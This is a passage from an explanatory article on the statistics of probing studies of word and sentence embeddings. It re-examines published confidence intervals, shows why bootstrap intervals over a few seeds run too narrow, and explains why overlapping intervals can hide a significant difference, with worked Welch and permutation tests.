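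The BERT intervals for this task look odd, however. Random predictions don't involve an encoder, so the half-width of their interval should be about the same in both sets of results. For sentence length it is 0.0013 in the GloVe table and 0.0006 in the BERT table, which is too large a difference to be chance if both come from 50 runs. Perhaps the number of runs differed, or the way of averaging AUC over the six classes. The result would still pass with the wider GloVe intervals.

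The comparison point matters for coordination inversion. BERT's score of 0.5049 is slightly higher than the one for sentence length, but its interval starts at 0.5028 and just overlaps the interval for random predictions, which ends at 0.5029. They overlap only because the baseline is also estimated from 50 noisy runs. The baseline's true value is known to be 0.5, and coordination inversion is clearly above that. Word content in BERT also clears 0.5, but by only 0.0002, which is weak evidence among twenty such results.

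The confidence level also affects whether a difference counts as significant. At 99 percent, the intervals for the tense scores of 0.9135 and 0.9118 overlap between 0.9127 and 0.9130, so by the stated rule destroying BERT's norm has no significant effect on tense. At 95 percent, the half-widths would shrink by a quarter and the intervals would separate. More runs would also narrow the intervals, to about half their width with 200 runs per condition and the same means.

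If a researcher required both a signal when only the norm is left and a significant drop when the norm is destroyed, top constituents would be the only BERT task to qualify. Bigram shift would fail despite having BERT's strongest norm signal, because destroying the norm lowers its score only from 0.9382 to 0.9371. The drop is presumably small because the dimension values already contain most of what the probe could learn from the norm. Leaving only the norm tests whether it carries information, while destroying it tests whether the probe's score depends on that information.

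Even the first experiment can miss information, because the probe doesn't receive the norm as a number and has to compute it from 768 random values. For bigram shift, the correlation of −0.32 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69 from the norm alone, but the probe reaches 0.556. For object number, the correlation of −0.06 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, and the probe reaches 0.5004 (the norm-only AUCs are own calculations, assuming normally distributed norms with equal spread in both classes). A score at the level of the random baselines therefore doesn't show that the norm contains no information.

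### Taxonomic embeddings: a larger effect and a stricter reading

*Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2023) applied the procedure to single words. The probe receives the vectors of two words, such as "north" and "direction", and predicts which word is more general. The pairs come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Klubička and Kelleher included each pair in both orders to make the two classes equally common, and kept 50,000 examples for testing.

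They compared four sets of word vectors, two from GloVe and two from SGNS, the training method behind many word2vec vectors. Each method had one set trained on ordinary text (thematic) and one trained on word sequences generated by random walks through WordNet (taxonomic).

| Word vectors | Original | Norm destroyed | Only norm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS, thematic | 0.9163 ±0.0004 | 0.9057 ±0.0004 | 0.5039 ±0.0008 |
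| SGNS, taxonomic | 0.9256 ±0.0003 | 0.9067 ±0.0005 | 0.5294 ±0.0010 |
| GloVe, thematic | 0.9327 ±0.0004 | 0.9110 ±0.0004 | 0.5002 ±0.0008 |
| GloVe, taxonomic | 0.8824 ±0.0005 | 0.8435 ±0.0008 | 0.6621 ±0.0008 |

The procedure again uses 50 runs. The paper doesn't give the confidence level, but it is probably still 99 percent, because the random baselines' intervals have half-widths between 0.0008 and 0.0012. The theoretical half-width is 0.0010 for a 99 percent interval and 0.0007 for a 95 percent one (own calculation).

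The conclusion for taxonomic GloVe holds under any reasonable decision rule. The norm alone gives an AUC of 0.66, about 0.16 above chance, a far larger margin than in any of the sentence tasks. It is informative because general words tend to have longer vectors than specific words, with median norms of 2.67 and 2.03, while in thematic GloVe the two medians are almost equal. Destroying the norm also lowers the score more than deleting half of each word's dimensions, which leaves it at 0.87.

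The thematic SGNS score of 0.5039 is significantly above the 0.5001 for random vectors, but Klubička and Kelleher write that such a minor difference may not be convincing evidence about the norm. In their abstract they conclude that only taxonomic embeddings carry taxonomic information in the norm. A year earlier they had counted the word-content result as evidence, though its gap was slightly smaller and its intervals were about as wide. In the later paper they consider the size of the difference as well as whether the intervals overlap. That is sensible with intervals this narrow, but they don't say how large a difference has to be to count as evidence.

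### Idioms: the same rule on two kinds of split

*Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2023) uses a probe to tell whether a phrase such as "blow the whistle" is meant idiomatically or literally. The dataset has only 1,205 sentences with 28 expressions. To prevent the probe from memorising expressions, Klubička and colleagues test it on seven that don't occur in the training data. They use the same seven in every run of the fixed setting and draw seven at random for each run of the resampled setting.

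| Vectors | Fixed split | Resampled split |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 0.7485 ±0.0003 | 0.7717 ±0.0022 |
| GloVe, norm destroyed | 0.7445 ±0.0006 | 0.7687 ±0.0021 |
| GloVe, first half of dimensions deleted | 0.7737 ±0.0005 | 0.7553 ±0.0023 |
| BERT, original | 0.8411 ±0.0002 | 0.8524 ±0.0016 |
| BERT, norm destroyed | 0.8413 ±0.0003 | 0.8532 ±0.0016 |
| BERT, first half of dimensions deleted | 0.8668 ±0.0002 | 0.8576 ±0.0016 |

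For the original vectors, the intervals are seven to eight times as wide when the test expressions change, and some conclusions also change. Destroying GloVe's norm lowers the score significantly on the fixed split but not on the resampled ones, so Klubička and colleagues attribute the drop to that particular split. Deleting the first half of GloVe's dimensions appears to improve the probe's score by 0.025 on the fixed split, far outside the intervals, but lowers it by 0.016 on resampled splits. For BERT, the improvement remains after resampling but shrinks from 0.026 to 0.005.

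These half-widths can't be converted into seed standard deviations with n = 50. The method section gives 50 runs, but Klubička and colleagues say in their discussion of the small dataset that they increased the number, without giving the new one. The random baselines suggest it was much larger. Even if all 1,205 sentences were in the test set, random predictions would have a standard deviation of about 0.017, and 50 runs would give a 99 percent interval of ±0.006. The published half-width on the fixed split is 0.0015, which would take at least several hundred runs (own calculation).

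Klubička and colleagues consider all four scores comparable to chance when only the norm is left. Applied mechanically, the overlap rule would give an absurd result for BERT on the resampled splits, where BERT scores 0.4978 ±0.0015 and random vectors score 0.5013 ±0.0013. These intervals don't overlap, so vectors with their original norms would be significantly worse than vectors with no information at all. BERT's interval does overlap with the interval for random predictions, 0.4998 ±0.0013.

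However, idiomatic sentences do have somewhat shorter vectors in both encoders. The correlations are about −0.18, not far from the −0.23 for BERT on odd man out, where the probe did detect a signal. The idiom dataset is about a hundred times smaller, so the probe may have too few examples to learn to recover the norm. Klubička and colleagues leave open whether the norm encodes idiomatic use, and suspect that the dataset is too small and unbalanced to settle the question.

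## How a bootstrap over seeds works and when its interval is too narrow

In the usual statistical sense, a bootstrap draws new samples from scores researchers already have, without training more probes. Training a probe 50 times with 50 new seeds is therefore not a bootstrap. Confusing the two does little harm with 50 runs, because resampling the scores gives almost the same interval as the t formula. With three or five runs, however, a bootstrap interval can be much too narrow.

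### Fresh runs and resampled runs

Klubička and Kelleher call their 50 runs a bootstrap and credit the idea to *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2018). That study measured how much word vectors change when the same algorithm runs again on the same text. Wendlandt and colleagues trained word2vec and GloVe vectors five times with different randomness (ten for some plots) and compared each word's ten nearest neighbours. Among three word2vec models trained on New York Times arts articles, pairs shared an average of only four of the ten neighbours for the word "international".

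Each of these models came from a new training run. Klubička and Kelleher also sample repeatedly from a training procedure, but they train probes and keep the encoder fixed, whereas Wendlandt and colleagues' seeds changed the word vectors themselves.

In the idiom study, Klubička and colleagues call their resampled splits "a form of bootstrapping", although they draw the seven test expressions for each split without repeats. More runs narrow the interval but add no new expressions. There are only 28, and two test sets share 1.75 of them on average (own calculation). The interval is therefore too narrow for a claim about idioms in general.

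The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. It suits a researcher who has one sample and can't easily collect another. The researcher treats the sample as if it were the population and draws from it repeatedly to see how much a statistic would vary. Efron and Robert Tibshirani's 1993 textbook remains a standard reference. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of sentence representations for ancient languages, cites the textbook for intervals made by resampling test sentences 1,000 times. The study reports the variation between seeds separately, after retraining one model three times.

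Resampling can only reproduce variation that is already in the results, so resampling the test results of a model trained with one seed can't show how much scores vary across seeds. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, measured both kinds of variation on three text classification tasks. When they resampled the test results, the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) had a standard deviation of about 0.015 or less. When they retrained with 100 new seeds, the standard deviation for transformer models exceeded 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. They fine-tuned the whole transformer, so most probes should vary much less. Their simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression, were stable across seeds.

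A bootstrap over seeds therefore starts with several trained probes and resamples their scores.

### The percentile bootstrap step by step

The most common version is the percentile bootstrap. Take again the five invented AUCs 0.914, 0.910, 0.915, 0.912 and 0.914, with a mean of 0.913:

1. Draw five scores at random from the five, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scores will appear more than once and others not at all. One resample might be 0.915, 0.910, 0.914, 0.914 and 0.914.
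2. Calculate the mean of the resample, here 0.9134.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 10,000, and sort the means.
4. For a 95 percent interval, read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the sorted means. For a 99 percent interval, use the 0.5th and 99.5th.

Five scores allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered draws, all equally likely, so a computer can go through every one instead of drawing at random. The results are (own calculation):

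| Interval for the mean | 95 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| t formula | 0.9105 to 0.9155 | 0.9089 to 0.9171 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.9112 to 0.9144 | 0.9108 to 0.9146 |

The 99 percent bootstrap interval is less than half as wide as the 99 percent t interval and narrower than even the 95 percent t interval.

### Why the bootstrap interval is narrower

Part of the difference arises because the bootstrap in effect divides the sum of squares by five, while the seed standard deviation applies a correction and divides by four. The resampled means therefore have a standard deviation of 0.0008, compared with a standard error of 0.0009.

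The larger part comes from t. With five runs, the t formula goes out 4.60 standard errors to allow for an imprecise estimate of the spread. The percentiles of the resampled means make no such allowance. If those means are roughly normally distributed, 99 percent of them lie within 2.58 of their standard deviations. The width of the bootstrap interval relative to the t interval is then about

√((n − 1)/n) × 2.58/t

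for n runs. If the scores themselves are also normally distributed, this gives the following figures for a 99 percent interval (own calculations):

| Runs | Value of t | Bootstrap width as a share of t width | Actual coverage of the bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.60 | 50 percent | 92 percent |
| 10 | 3.25 | 75 percent | 96 percent |
| 20 | 2.86 | 88 percent | 98 percent |
| 50 | 2.68 | 95 percent | 98.6 percent |

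Coverage is the share of intervals, over many repetitions, that contain the true mean. With five runs, a "99 percent" bootstrap interval misses the true mean about 8 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

With 50 runs, the choice of method hardly matters. If Klubička and Kelleher had resampled their scores, the half-widths for BERT's tense results would have shrunk from 0.0008 and 0.0012 to about 0.00076 and 0.00114, and the two intervals would still barely overlap.

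*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes bootstrap intervals as often more robust than a simple normal approximation, especially for metrics that combine several tasks. The bootstrap is useful for such metrics because it works for statistics that have no simple formula for their standard error, such as medians and fitted curves. It is a poor choice for a plain mean over a few seeds. The normal approximation already makes that interval too narrow because it uses the normal distribution instead of the t distribution, and the bootstrap interval is about 11 percent narrower still with five runs (own calculation).

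The percentile method is also unreliable with few test examples. In simulations, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the coverage of 95 percent intervals was routinely too low when a classifier's accuracy was at least 80 percent and there were fewer than 50 test items. A variant called BCa, which shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skew, did better. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) also found higher coverage for BCa in all 99 comparisons, across nine sample sizes and eleven metrics.

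However, BCa can't fix the bootstrap's narrow interval when there are only three seeds. The mean of a resample always lies between the lowest and highest observed scores, so no choice of percentiles can extend the interval beyond them.

### With three seeds, the interval is the range

Suppose a researcher has three different scores. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ordered resamples, and only one consists entirely of the lowest score. That resample has the lowest possible mean, which equals the lowest score. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7 percent, which is more than 2.5 percent, so the 2.5th percentile of the resampled means is the lowest score. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the highest score.

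With three scores, the 95 percent bootstrap interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. The 99 percent interval is the same, as is any other with a level above 92.6 percent. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because three scores can form only ten different combinations.

If the scores come from a continuous, symmetric distribution, this "95 percent" interval contains the true mean only 75 percent of the time. Each run is equally likely to land above or below the mean, and the range misses the mean only when all three runs land on the same side. The chance of that is 1/8 for each side, or 1/4 in total.

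Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, report intervals of exactly this kind. They trained three small transformers to find a given digit of a number written in another base, and used linear probes to test whether the networks represented intermediate steps of the calculation. They drew 100,000 resamples of the three networks' results for each interval. (Each seed here produces a new network, so the intervals reflect variation in the encoder.) For some results they also give the individual scores, in percent, and these match the ends of the intervals:

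| Result | Three networks | Mean | Published 95 percent interval | t interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems | 99.50, 100.00, 100.00 | 99.83 | 99.50 to 100.00 | 99.12 to 100.55 |
| Answers that follow information swapped in from another problem, one layer | 81.13, 79.03, 42.72 | 67.63 | 42.72 to 81.13 | 14 to 121 |

The t intervals extend past 100 percent, an impossible score, because the formula assumes normally distributed scores. Their width is still reasonable, because three networks provide little information about the average network. In the second row, one network behaves very differently from the other two, and three networks are too few to tell whether such networks are rare or common.

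The 75 percent figure doesn't apply exactly to scores this close to a ceiling, and the true coverage could be lower. In another of Darade and Thorat's tests, all three networks score 100 percent, so the interval runs from 100.00 to 100.00. If one network in five failed that test, three networks would still all pass it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Darade and Thorat describe their intervals as descriptive summaries of the variation across seeds, not finely estimated population intervals. That description is accurate, but a reader who sees only "95% CI" next to a number will probably assume it is a finely estimated population interval. Their main conclusions don't depend on the intervals. When they swapped in information at every layer from a problem that asked for a different digit, the answer followed the swapped information 99.84 percent of the time on average. The answer never followed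 the swapped information when the problems differed only in the number or the base.

Under the same assumptions, four or five seeds are still too few for a bootstrap interval to reach 95 percent coverage. The interval lies within the range of the scores, which contains the mean 87.5 percent of the time with four seeds and 93.75 percent with five. *RUBRIC* (2026), a study of classification with unbalanced classes, notes that five seeds give only 126 distinct resamples, so the coverage of its intervals may differ from 95 percent.

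*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses all 256 ordered resamples of four runs and interprets an interval that excludes zero as agreement across those runs, not as statistical significance. Even if all four runs favour the same method, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. With so few runs, the scores themselves are more useful than any interval, and the study prints all four next to each interval so readers can see whether a difference appears in every run or comes from only one.

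### Resampling three seeds in many places at once

Wu and Wei also have only three seeds for each probe, but their bootstrap is more informative, because they want an interval for a curve fitted to many probes. One of their curves describes how probe error falls with the size of the encoder:

error = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For judging whether statements are true, they fit A and the exponent α to the average errors on seven Qwen2.5 models.

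To get the interval, they redraw the three seeds with replacement separately for each of the seven models, average the redrawn errors and refit the curve. They do this 200 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting exponents, which gives a 90 percent interval of 0.205 to 0.225 around an estimate of 0.216. Each model has ten possible combinations of seeds, which makes ten million across the seven models. The exponent can therefore take many values, and its interval isn't just the range of three scores.

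Adding more models does not make up for the missing correction for spread. With three seeds per model, the bootstrap standard error is √(2/3) of the correct value, or about 18 percent too small. If the seed noise is normally distributed, independent and equally large for all seven models, a 90 percent interval for the exponent contains the true value only about 80 percent of the time (own calculation). Widening the interval by a factor of √(3/2), or about 22 percent, brings the coverage close to 90 percent.

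The interval also treats the seven models as fixed. The points don't lie exactly on the curve, mainly because models differ in ways that their size doesn't explain. Wu and Wei give a standard error of 0.02 for the exponent based on this scatter, which implies a 90 percent interval of about 0.18 to 0.26, four times as wide as the one from the seeds (own calculation). Fits to only five neighbouring model sizes give exponents from 0.175 to 0.235, also well beyond the seed-based interval. The narrow interval shows that retraining the probes on the same seven models would barely change the exponent, but not how well the exponent would hold for other models.

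### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

Kramár and colleagues train 100 probes for each design, each with a different seed, and select the one with the lowest validation loss. They need an interval that shows how much the selected probe's test loss would vary if they repeated this with another 100 seeds.

The t formula doesn't apply to the test loss of the probe with the lowest validation loss, because it describes the mean of the 100 probes. That probe's test loss can vary much more than the mean, because validation loss only roughly predicts test loss. For one of the ten designs, picking the seed with the lowest validation loss lowered the test loss from the median seed's 0.076 to 0.045. For another, it raised the test loss from 0.084 to 0.086, even though the best of the 100 seeds on the test data reached 0.047.

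The ordinary bootstrap also fails. It would draw 100 probes with replacement from the original 100, select the one with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss. The best probe by validation loss appears in 63 percent of resamples (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and is selected whenever it appears. The second-best is selected in 23 percent of resamples and the third-best in 9 percent. In 95 percent of resamples, the recorded value is therefore one of just three test losses (own calculation). If those three are close together, the interval will be tiny, however much the selected probe's test loss would vary across fresh sets of seeds. Kramár and colleagues call such intervals degenerate.

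The bootstrap also works poorly for other statistics that depend on a few extreme observations. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) estimated the 99th percentile of losses from samples of 200 stock-market returns. The ordinary bootstrap's 95 percent intervals contained the true value in only 73 percent of samples for the Nasdaq and 75 percent for the S&P 500.

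To avoid the problem, Kramár and colleagues smooth the data before they resample:

1. They pair each seed's validation loss with its test loss and leave out failed training runs.
2. They convert each test loss t to log(t/(1 − t)). This can be any number, so the smoothing can't produce a loss below 0 or above 1.
3. They fit a kernel density estimate to the pairs. This places a small bell-shaped bump on each pair and adds the bumps up into a smooth surface, which is high where pairs are common.
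4. They draw a full set of artificial pairs from this surface, select the one with the lowest validation loss and convert its test loss back to the original scale.
5. They repeat the previous step 20,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the selected test losses.

Each artificial set now has its own winner, close to the real probes but not identical to any of them. The interval needn't be symmetric around the reported test loss. If the real winner's test loss is unusually high for a probe selected this way, most of the interval will lie below that loss, and the error bar on a plot will look almost one-sided.

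The result depends on how wide the bumps are. Kramár and colleagues use Scott's rule, a standard formula based on the number of points. For 100 pairs, it sets each bump's standard deviation to 46 percent of the data's, so the artificial pairs are about 10 percent more spread out than the real ones (own calculation). The smoothing also extends the surface below the lowest validation loss that any real probe achieved. Most of the artificial winners come from this region, where the behavior of test loss is partly assumed. Training many more sets of 100 probes and comparing the winners would check the interval directly, and this takes much less compute for probes than for language models.

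Kramár and colleagues also use resampling to estimate how often one design's winning seed would have a lower test loss than another's if both designs had 100 seeds. Their selected design beats a standard attention probe in more than 99.6 percent of resamples, but beats a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system, in only 51 percent. They say these comparisons use empirical distributions and don't mention smoothing. If they didn't smooth, the comparisons depend almost entirely on each design's three or four best validation seeds, and the 99.6 percent figure overstates the certainty of the result.

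## Why overlapping intervals can hide a significant difference

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a significant difference between the means. For example, BERT's tense score is 0.9135 ±0.0008 with the original norms and 0.9118 ±0.0012 with random norms. The 99 percent intervals overlap, so the difference is not significant under Klubička and Kelleher's rule. But a 99 percent interval for the difference itself runs from 0.0003 to 0.0031 (own calculation), which excludes zero.

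Many researchers take overlapping intervals to mean that a difference is not significant. The 2026 editorial *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this as a common misreading of confidence intervals. In *The Significance of Differences Interval*, Radean examined all articles that two leading political science journals published in 2016. In 55 percent of them, the compared estimates had overlapping intervals and the article reported no test of the difference. Radean also cites a 2001 search in which the statisticians Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in 22 health science journals that used or recommended the overlap rule. In a survey for *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 published researchers adjusted a figure until two means with error bars looked just significantly different.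 Their answers suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance.

### How large a gap each rule requires

Let SE₁ and SE₂ be the standard errors of the two means, and let z be the number of standard errors in each arm of an interval. For large samples z is 1.96 at 95 percent confidence and 2.58 at 99 percent. The arms of the two intervals have lengths z × SE₁ and z × SE₂, so the intervals separate only if

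gap between the means > z(SE₁ + SE₂)

A direct test uses the standard error of the difference. When the means are independent, their variances add, and the difference is significant if

gap between the means > z√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The second threshold is lower because independent errors partly cancel. The gap would be wrong by the full z(SE₁ + SE₂) only if one mean were far too high and the other far too low, which rarely happens. The right-hand side of the second formula is also the half-width of the confidence interval for the difference between the two means, called the difference interval. The difference is significant if this interval excludes zero.

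Intervals that don't overlap always mean a significant difference at the matching level. The proof takes one line:

(SE₁ + SE₂)² = SE₁² + SE₂² + 2 × SE₁ × SE₂

The last term can't be negative, so SE₁ + SE₂ is at least as large as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and any gap that passes the first threshold also passes the second. *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* (Wright, Klein and Wieczorek, 2019) gives this proof and uses US Census Bureau data to show that a gap can pass the second threshold without passing the first. In 2011 the average journey to work took 24.51 minutes in Colorado (standard error 0.19) and 24.11 minutes in Michigan (standard error 0.10). The 90 percent intervals, 24.20 to 24.82 and 23.95 to 24.27, overlap. But the 90 percent interval for the difference is 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, which excludes zero, so the difference is significant at the 0.10 level.

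Readers can make the same check on a published table without knowing the standard errors, if both intervals have the same confidence level and come from the same number of runs. They square the two half-widths, add the squares, take the square root and compare the result with the gap between the scores. For tense, the overlap rule requires a gap of 0.0008 + 0.0012 = 0.0020, and the direct test requires √(0.0008² + 0.0012²) = 0.0014. The observed gap is 0.0017, so the difference is significant even though the intervals overlap.

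The two half-widths behave like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The overlap rule compares the gap between the means with the sum of the half-widths, while the direct test compares it with the triangle's long side. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) describes a graphical test by Sall that uses the same geometry. It draws a circle around each mean, with the half-width of the mean's 95 percent interval as the radius. If the circles cross at a right angle, the p-value for the difference is 0.05.

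### The significance level that the overlap rule applies

If the standard errors are equal, the overlap rule requires a gap of 2z standard errors and the direct test a gap of √2 × z, so the overlap rule demands 41 percent more. The false-positive rate falls much further than that figure suggests, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, calculate this effective significance level for several cases. The table adds others (every 99 percent figure except the first, and both rows with a correlation, are own calculations):

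| Standard errors of the two means | Effective level with 95 percent intervals | Effective level with 99 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0056 | 0.00027 |
| One twice the other | 0.0085 | 0.00055 |
| One five times the other | 0.021 | 0.0024 |
| One ten times the other | 0.032 | 0.0048 |
| Equal, means correlated at +0.5 | 0.00009 | 0.0000003 |
| Equal, means correlated at −0.5 | 0.024 | 0.0029 |

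A researcher who applies the overlap rule to 99 percent intervals may expect one false positive in 100 comparisons of equal means. With equal standard errors and large samples, the rate is about one in 3,700, or 0.00027. With 50 runs per probe and the t formula, it is almost the same, at 0.00026 (own calculation), and with fewer runs it is lower. Maghsoodloo and Huang quote earlier simulations with 95 percent intervals, in which the false positive rate was 0.0055 with 50 measurements per group and 0.0039 with five.

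The rule becomes less strict as the standard errors become more unequal. If SE₂ is tiny, both SE₁ + SE₂ and √(SE₁² + SE₂²) are close to SE₁. If one of the two values is known exactly, checking whether it lies inside the other interval is an ordinary significance test. This applies when comparing a probe's interval with the chance value of 0.5, but not with the interval of a random baseline.

Correlation matters because it changes the standard error of the difference to

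√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two means. If ρ is positive, the means tend to be too high or too low together, and more of the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one from the other. The separate intervals give no sign of this. If the Colorado and Michigan estimates had a correlation of 0.7, their intervals would look exactly the same, but the interval for the difference would shrink to between 0.17 and 0.63 minutes. Armstrong and Poirier, in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, calculate that with a correlation of 0.95, two 95 percent intervals can overlap by more than 80 percent of their length and still belong to significantly different estimates. Only at a correlation of −1 do the overlap rule and the direct test always agree.

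Two probes' scores become correlated when their runs come in pairs that share a random choice, for example when run 1 of both probes uses the same random split of the data. Sharing a test set doesn't by itself correlate the scores, because the test set stays the same across the runs used to compute a seed interval and so adds nothing to the variation between them.

This could matter for the idiom study, in which destroying GloVe's norm lowered the score significantly on the fixed split but not on resampled splits, where it fell from 0.7717 ±0.0022 to 0.7687 ±0.0021. If the runs are independent, the difference on resampled splits is 0.0030 ±0.0030, which is too close to the threshold to tell from rounded figures whether it is significant. If both conditions used the same splits and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be 0.0030 ±0.0022 and clearly significant (own calculations).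 Destroying the norm may therefore lower the score on new splits too.

### Comparisons in the BERT table that change

Klubička and Kelleher's BERT table has several gaps between the two thresholds or close to them. The table below lists the most informative ones, with thresholds calculated from the published half-widths (own calculations):

| Task and comparison | Observed gap | Gap required by the overlap rule | Gap required by a direct test |
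|---|---|---|---|
| Tense: original vectors and norm destroyed | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |
| Bigram shift: original vectors and norm destroyed | 0.0011 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |
| Word content: only norm left and random vectors | 0.0016 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |
| Coordination inversion: only norm left and random vectors | 0.0035 | 0.0040 | 0.0028 |
| Coordination inversion: only norm left and random predictions | 0.0042 | 0.0043 | 0.0030 |
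| Coordination inversion: only norm left and everything destroyed | 0.0034 | 0.0056 | 0.0041 |

The tense difference remains significant after allowing for rounding. Even if the unrounded gap were 0.0016 and both half-widths were as large as rounding allows, the direct test would require a gap of only 0.0015. Destroying BERT's norm therefore lowers the tense score slightly, but the drop may be a side effect of the noise, since the probe scores at chance when only the norm is left.

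The published figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether the difference on bigram shift is significant. The gap is just below the direct threshold, but the unrounded gap could be above it.

The coordination inversion task matters more for the claim about the norm. With only the norm left, the probe scores 0.5049 ±0.0021, and on random vectors it scores 0.5014 ±0.0019. The intervals overlap between 0.5028 and 0.5033, so Klubička and Kelleher group the norm-only score with the random baselines and conclude that BERT's norm holds no relevant information for this task. However, the difference between the two scores is 0.0035 ±0.0028, an interval that excludes zero, so it is significant. The norm-only score is also significantly above the score for random predictions.

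Fully destroyed vectors score 0.5015 ±0.0035. This differs from the norm-only score by 0.0034 ±0.0041, which is not significant. Yet Klubička and Kelleher point out that random vectors and fully destroyed vectors are arguably the same condition, and their means are almost identical, at 0.5014 and 0.5015. The two comparisons give different results only because the interval for fully destroyed vectors is nearly twice as wide as the one for random vectors.

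That width is suspiciously large, because 50 runs of random rankings should give a half-width of about 0.0022, as in the tense task. A half-width of 0.0035 would fit about 22 runs. If the half-width were 0.0022 and the mean stayed the same, the last comparison in the table would also be significant (own calculations).

### What this does to the claim about the norm

Under Klubička and Kelleher's criterion, the norm carries information if the probe scores above the random baselines when only the norm is left, and drops to their level when the norm is destroyed too. Coordination inversion fails the first condition under the overlap rule but passes it with direct tests. It also passes the second with direct tests, because the probe's scores on the fully destroyed vectors are indistinguishable from the random baselines.

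But the criterion doesn't test the fall itself. One score can be significantly above a baseline and another not, without the two scores being significantly different from each other. Radean illustrates this with a study of Israeli appeal courts. Panels that included both Jewish and Arab judges shortened prison terms by 2.76 months for Arab defendants, which was significant, and by 1.40 months for Jewish defendants, which was not. The study's conclusion was that the effect depended on the defendant's ethnicity. But with the standard errors and correlation that Radean reports, the difference between the two effects is 1.35 months, with a 95 percent interval from −0.49 to 3.20 (own calculation). Coordination inversion shows the same pattern. The norm-only score is above the baseline and the fully destroyed score isn't, but the published difference between them is not significant.

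Klubička and Kelleher report a weak correlation of −0.06 between BERT's norm and the labels for coordination inversion. In 10,000 sentences, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.03. The norm-only score is also well above the known chance value of 0.5. Together with the direct tests, these results make it likely that BERT's norm slightly reflects coordination inversion and that the overlap rule hid this.

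The same applies to word content, though less securely. The norm-only score of 0.5013 is significantly above the score for random vectors, but not above the score for fully destroyed vectors (difference 0.0013 ±0.0017). Across both encoders and all ten tasks, the overlap rule separates the norm-only score from the random-vector score in eight of 20 cases, and the direct test does so in ten (own calculation). The direct test adds coordination inversion and word content in BERT, and it keeps the other eight because scores whose intervals don't overlap always pass it. The central claim that vector norms can carry linguistic information stands, but the list of tasks for which BERT's norm carries none is probably too long.

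### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test is a standard way to compare two independent means. It divides the gap by its standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

To turn t into a p-value, a researcher also needs the degrees of freedom, which determine how much the t distribution allows for an imprecisely estimated spread. For a single mean they equal the number of runs minus one. For two means with n₁ and n₂ runs, Welch's approximation is

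(SE₁² + SE₂²)² / (SE₁⁴/(n₁ − 1) + SE₂⁴/(n₂ − 1))

The older pooled t-test assumes that both groups have the same spread. Welch's test drops this assumption, which suits probes because destroying part of the representation can make the scores vary more. Maghsoodloo and Huang first test whether the spreads are equal and pool them if they seem to be. When both probes have the same number of runs, the choice between the pooled test and Welch's has little effect, because both give the same t and differ only in their degrees of freedom.

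The test needs only the means, the standard errors and the numbers of runs, so readers can often apply it to published results. For BERT's tense scores, dividing the half-widths of the confidence intervals by the t value of 2.68 for 50 runs gives standard errors of 0.00030 and 0.00045. The standard error of the difference is 0.00054, t is 3.2 with 85 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.002 (own calculation). For coordination inversion, the p-value is about 0.001 against random vectors and 0.03 against fully destroyed vectors. The difference from fully destroyed vectors would be significant at the 0.05 level, but not at the 0.01 level that Klubička and Kelleher use.

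With few runs, Welch's test is better than combining the half-widths of two t intervals. The five invented AUCs from before, 0.914, 0.910, 0.915, 0.912 and 0.914, have a mean of 0.913. If a second probe gets 0.911, 0.908, 0.910, 0.907 and 0.909, its mean is 0.909. The 95 percent intervals, 0.9105 to 0.9155 and 0.9070 to 0.9110, overlap slightly. Combining their half-widths gives a difference of 0.0040 ±0.0032. Welch's test gives ±0.0027 because it estimates the spread from all ten runs and so has 7.6 degrees of freedom instead of four. Its p-value is about 0.009.

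### A permutation test over runs

A permutation test avoids the assumption that scores are normally distributed. If the choice of probe made no difference, any of the ten scores above could equally well have come from either probe. The test checks how unusual the actual grouping is:

1. Calculate the observed difference between the two means, here 0.004.
2. Pool the ten scores and divide them into two groups of five in every possible way. There are 252 ways.
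3. Count the divisions that give a difference of at least 0.004 in either direction. There are six, including the actual one.
4. Divide by the number of divisions. The p-value is 6/252, or 0.024.

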